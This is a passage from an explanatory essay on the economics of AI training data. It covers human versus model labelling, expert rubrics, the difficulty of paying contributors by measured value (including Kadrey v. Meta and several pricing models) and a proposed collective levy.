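Human labels become the better choice at about $3,200. With a bias of five points, that would happen at about $130. As in the helpfulness results, synthetic labels bring rapid early progress and human labels lead later. *When is a better LLM worth paying for?* (2026) treats the general case, in which every source of labels, human or model, has its own price, bias and variance.

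A company can use model labels for some examples and human labels for others. Xu and colleagues' system answers each question several times and uses its own label when most of the answers agree. It sends the least consistent cases to an expert, along with some consistent ones that look unlike any problem the expert has confirmed, because a model can be consistently wrong. On school mathematics problems, this raised a Llama model's accuracy from 23.5% to 43.6% over four rounds, compared with 39.4% for the best method that used only the expert's labels. Agreement between answers is a good sign of correctness in mathematics but may be a poor one in matters of taste.

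*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person, depending on how uncertain its label is. It sets the cut-offs to keep the overall error rate below a chosen limit with high probability, and it reduced annotation costs by 78.5% in tests. The saving depends on the local prices of human and model labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a human label cost only 8.3 cents per comment, compared with 0.1 cents for a model label.

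#### Using experts to write the rules

Experts can also improve the instructions that models follow when they label data. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts gave feedback on a few cases where several models disagreed, and the models used it to revise their annotation guidelines. The revised guidelines worked better than ones the experts had written by hand. One expert judgement can affect every later label, so its value grows with the amount of data still to be labelled.

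Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, work in a similar way. A preference comparison covers only two answers, but an AI judge can use a rubric to score any number of new ones during training. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 1,000 tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria. After training on these tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on new tasks, almost matching a model about 60 times as large that didn't have this training. The smaller model also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests. But the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert data, and they didn't train a comparison model on rubrics written by AI.

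*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written rubrics with model-written ones, although for judging answers and not for training. It used 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, and in many of them the worse answer was longer or better presented. AI judges were about 27 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Adding more model-written criteria brought little further improvement, because the models tended to miss requirements left unstated in the request.

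Automatic methods are reducing the work of writing rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) improves AI-written rubrics by choosing the most useful drafts, filling gaps and removing misleading criteria. It still recommends that experts review every rubric, which takes them much less time than writing one from scratch.

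## From measured contribution to payment

Many people think that contributors should be paid what their data adds to a model. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A company can measure what each contribution adds.
2. One way of measuring it is the right one.
3. The measured amount is a fair price, or at least an efficient one.

All three may hold for a handful of large sources, but they are much harder to defend for one document among billions.

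### Measuring closely enough to pay

A company can use a rough ranking to choose data, but to set a payment it needs to know how much the data contributed. Detecting an effect a hundredth the size of the run-to-run variation takes 160,000 training runs in each arm, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the effect would take 2 million in each. Estimates that avoid retraining take far less computation, but different methods often disagree, and the size of a score is less reliable than the ranking.

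Errors in the estimates also cost money. Suppose nobody's data has any effect, but the estimates vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of $10. The company can pay everyone with a positive estimate, but it can't realistically charge the rest. It would pay an average of about $4 per person for useless data, and anyone could earn more by submitting more worthless files.

Measurement is more realistic when a company buys data from a few large suppliers, because it can afford to retrain the model without each supplier's data and the effects are large enough to detect.

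### The adding-up problem

Even with perfect measurements, the company has to decide which measure to pay by. Suppose a model trained on data from n interchangeable people is worth √n units. With 10,000 people, it is worth 100 units. Removing any one person lowers its value by √10,000 − √9,999, or about 0.005 units. Paying each person this leave-one-out value distributes only about 50 of the 100 units.

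The shortfall grows as returns diminish faster. If the total value is n^a, paying everyone their marginal contribution distributes only the fraction a of that value. With an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the contributors would get a tenth of the model's value rather than half, even though the model could not exist without them.

Other rules divide the 100 units differently:

| Rule | Each person | All 10,000 people | Company |
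|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.005 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal shares | 0.01 | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley value, contributors only | 0.01 | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley value, company included | 0.0033 | 33 | 67 |

When contributors are similar, the Shapley value gives each an equal share, so there is no need to calculate it. The last row treats the company as another player, because the data earns nothing without the company's computers and engineers. A contributor then gets credit only in orders where the company comes before them, and ends up with less than their marginal contribution. Requiring payments to add up to the total therefore doesn't settle how much the contributors should get, because someone first has to decide who shares the total.

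Equal shares can attract too much data, although they seem fairer than marginal payments. Suppose a model trained on data from n people is worth √n units, and each person puts in 0.005 units of effort, measured on the same scale. With marginal payments, people join until there are 10,000 of them. The model is then worth 100 units and their effort totals 50, which leaves a surplus of 50. With equal shares, each person gets 1/√n, so people keep joining until there are 40,000. The model is then worth 200 units, but the effort also totals 200, so there is no surplus.

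This is a good reason to pay marginal contributions for data that people haven't produced yet. It matters less for text already on the web, because a higher payment now can't change how much people wrote, so the choice of how to pay for that text is mainly about fairness.

Equal shares ignore quality, so someone who uploads blank pages gets as much as anyone else. But the gain from measuring each person's contribution can be small. Equal shares would give Ana, Ben and Chen 4.67 points each, compared with Shapley values of 4.33, 4.33 and 5.33. Equal shares and Shapley values also both reward people for entering the same data under two names.

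### A single book in *Kadrey v. Meta*

The difference between one contribution and all of them together became a legal issue when thirteen authors, including the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta. The company had downloaded their books from online collections of pirated works and used them to train its Llama models. Meta claimed fair use, which in US law permits some copying without permission. In judging fair use, courts consider whether the use harms the market for the original, and the authors said Meta had deprived them of licence fees.

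Meta's lawyers argued in their *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that any one book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution" to a model's performance, and concluded that a market for licensing such books could not form. Vanity Fair's *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books* (2025) quotes the measurement behind this argument. An expert witness for Meta said that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise".

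That result would be expected even if the whole collection were essential, because the effect of one book is too small to detect. Suppose that 7 million books together raise a benchmark score by 5 points. The average book then accounts for less than a millionth of a point, about 80,000 times smaller than 0.06 points.

General benchmarks also contain few questions that depend on any particular novel. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) uses a more specific test that compares models' performance on individual books in Books3, a collection of pirated books, with their performance on books outside it.

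Meta's researchers had also tested books in bulk by replacing part of Llama's training data with books from LibGen, one of the pirated collections, and retraining the model. The retrained model's benchmark results improved notably.

*Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), written by the authors' lawyers, argues that the low marginal value of individual books doesn't prevent a market, because publishers can obtain their authors' consent and license many books together. It cites a Meta plan from June 2024 to license 10% to 20% of the text for Llama 4, and Meta's estimate that OpenAI was spending well over $230 million a year on licensed data.

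Meta's better argument was that making deals would cost too much. If 7 million books are worth $100 million to a developer, the average book is worth about $14, much less than it costs to negotiate with an author. Meta said that publishers often lacked the necessary rights, so it would have needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of separate negotiations. This could explain why no market had formed, but it would not show that the books were worthless. Collective licences could reduce the cost if enough authors agreed to them.

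Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta in June 2025 without deciding what a book was worth as training data. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he accepted that books are especially valuable for training. But he found that lost licence fees don't count as market harm when the copying serves a new purpose, since otherwise every copyright owner could claim such a loss. He thought authors could have a much stronger case if AI-generated books were reducing their sales, but the plaintiffs had presented no evidence of that. The ruling applies only to the thirteen authors who sued.

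### Four possible prices

The judge was concerned with what authors might lose, while Meta's expert had measured what a model gained. These amounts can be very different, and neither has to match the market price.

Suppose that the company already has Ana's and Ben's notes and wants Chen's. Each point of accuracy is worth $100 to it.

| Basis for the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| What Chen's notes add to the model | $400 |
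| What it costs Chen to supply them | $20 |
| What another student would charge for equivalent notes | $50 |
| What Chen loses in tutoring income because of the model | $600 |

In a market, Chen would get between $20 and $50. The company won't pay $400 for something it can buy elsewhere for $50. The other student's notes would lead to the same model, so Chen will lose his tutoring income whether or not he sells. He therefore gains from any price above $20.

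This price is efficient, since the company gets the notes and both sides gain, but it doesn't measure what the notes contribute. Their contribution is the most the company could pay without losing money, and competition between sellers can push the price far below that.

#### The cost of writing the data

Another approach is to ask what the data would cost to produce. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write the training data for 64 language models from scratch. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This comes to about $2.14 per thousand words, or $150 for a novel.

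Even at this rate, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as training for every model, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the data cost with the annual revenue of ten companies that train such models. It exceeded 10% of revenue for eight of them and the entire revenue for three.

The wage and writing speed are deliberately low. The same method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million, excluding printing. However, assuming that a developer would replace every word raises the estimate, because a developer that had to pay for all its text would use less. If value grows with the square root of the amount of data, half the data gives 71% of the value at half the price.

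Kandpal and Raffel show that language models depend on an enormous amount of unpaid work. Their figures depend only on the number of words, so they don't measure how much that work adds to a model. People wrote much of the text for other purposes, and some of them have already been paid for it. Whether AI companies owe those writers a second payment is a question of fairness, which can't be settled by estimating the cost of writing.

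#### Prices based on data valuation

*Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a market in which sellers charge as much as buyers are willing to pay. Buyers use data valuation to estimate how much each dataset would improve their models, and express that gain in money. Sellers can see these estimates and know the buyers' budgets. Roughly, a buyer will pay up to the gain or the money left in its budget, whichever is smaller.

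Since a seller can sell the same data more than once, the best price depends on what all the buyers would pay. If one would pay up to $100 and another up to $40, the seller earns more by charging $100 and selling once. If the second would pay up to $60, the seller earns more by charging $60 and selling to both.

Zhang and colleagues argue that paying this much also benefits buyers in the long run. They assume that underpaid sellers are less likely to return, and that buyers value future purchases enough for this to matter. Suppose a dataset is worth $2 to a buyer in each period, but the buyer has only $1 to spend, so the full price is $1. Each period's gain counts for 5% less than the one before. Paying $1 every time gives the buyer a total gain of $20. Paying 90 cents raises the gain per purchase from $1 to $1.10, but if the seller then has a 10% chance of leaving for good after each sale,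 the total falls to about $7.60.

The result depends on how sellers react to underpayment. Under the participation rule in the paper's simulations, a seller underpaid by 1% would leave within 100 periods about 63% of the time. Real annotators who need the money may stay even when the pay is poor, and the paper cites evidence that many are underpaid.

The result also requires buyers to have less money than the data is worth to them. If the buyer in the example had $2, the full price would be $2 and it would gain nothing from any purchase, so it would do better to pay less and risk losing the seller. The theorem therefore doesn't cover companies that can afford the full value of the data, which are the ones people most want to see paying more.

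Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts of their proposal separately. In the first test, they bought training examples in mathematics, medicine and physical reasoning for three small language models. Valuing examples by keyword search or gradient similarity produced better models than valuing them equally or at random. This supports using data valuation to decide what to buy.

The second test simulated 100 periods of trading between two buyers and ten sellers. Full prices gave sellers the highest profits and the better-funded buyer the largest total gain. The poorer buyer did worse at first but gained in the long run. With lower prices, sellers left and trade collapsed. But the simulation assumed that underpaid sellers would leave, so the collapse isn't independent evidence that real sellers would. One of the lower prices, a flat 10% of the average dataset's value, was meant to represent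 current practice, but that figure was also assumed.

#### When one person's data reveals another's

Prices can also be low because sellers have little privacy left to protect. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies platforms that buy personal information. Because people resemble each other, one person's data reveals something about others. Someone whose information has mostly been revealed already by other people's data has little reason to hold out for a high price.

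Suppose that Ana and Ben each value their privacy at $10, and that either one's data reveals 80% of what a company wants to know about the other. If Ben sells, Ana has already lost $8 worth of privacy, so she'll accept anything over $2 for the rest. The same is true of Ben. The company can buy both people's data for about $4, although Ana and Ben lose $20 worth of privacy. If the data is worth $14 to the company, it makes a profit of $10 from a trade that leaves the three of them $6 worse off in total.

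The data in this example can be harmful to give up and useful to the company despite its low price. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and that shutting down a data market can make people better off.

That argument is about privacy, which matters less for a published novel. But authors and artists are in a similarly weak bargaining position. Refusing to license her work does little to protect an illustrator if the model can learn the same style from other artists.

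#### Compensation for lost income

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, compares ways to apply copyright to AI training in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He assumes that AI companies use too much content to negotiate a licence with each owner. An article from the Rotman School describes a way to compensate creators without such negotiations. AI companies could train on anything, but creators whose businesses suffered could claim lost profits, calculated as what they would have earned without the AI minus what they earn now.

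Under this rule, a novelist whose annual profit falls from $40,000 to $30,000 because of AI gets $10,000, however little her books improved the model. The writer of a free software manual that improved the model a lot gets nothing. The rule makes sense if the aim is to keep people writing books, since the payment replaces the income that made writing worthwhile.

The novelist's lost income is hard to estimate because no one can observe what she would have earned without AI. The loss is also hard to connect to the use of her work. A model trained without her novels would write fiction almost as well, so she would lose nearly as much. A novelist whose books were never used could suffer the same loss. Compensation for lost income therefore works better as protection against competition from AI than as payment for data.

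### Paying collectively

A collective scheme can avoid measuring individual contributions. *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published in November 2026 by the European digital policy think tank Open Future, proposes a scheme in which companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund. This would apply to models trained on publicly available content, wherever they were trained. In return, copyright owners could no longer opt out of training on such content. Paywalled content would stay outside the scheme, and owners could still license it.

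Most of the money would go to creators and other rightholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, but companies would have to pay if they sold access to those models.

The strongest argument for this is that individual deals leave most people out. Open Future points out that licensing happens mainly between the largest AI developers and the largest rightholders. Small creators rarely get an offer, and small developers can't afford the deals. Kandpal and Raffel add that most web pages don't identify their authors in a form that computers can read, so even a company that knew the exact value of every page wouldn't know whom to pay for most of them.

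The individual payments could be small. A 5% levy on €1 billion of revenue would raise €50 million, or €10 each for 5 million creators. Creators would also lose the right to refuse unless they put their work behind a paywall. A levy on revenue gives nobody a reason to produce more useful data. Open Future does not say how large the shares should be, so the hardest decisions about who gets what have yet to be made.

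Data valuation could help with some of those decisions. If content were split into five broad groups, such as news and fiction, a developer could calculate Shapley values by training small models a few times on each of the 32 combinations. The fund could use the results to divide money among the groups, then use a simpler rule within each one. People would still have to choose the groups and the tests, and both choices would affect the payments.

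Payment by attribution already exists in AI search. In 2025 the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, announced a licensing partnership with ProRata, which designed its service to share half its revenue with publishers according to how much their articles contributed to its answers. Crediting articles for a particular answer is much easier than tracing their effect through the training of a model. Open Future's levy would not cover this kind of use, so a publisher could receive both a share of the fund for training and a payment each time an AI service used one of its articles in an answer.
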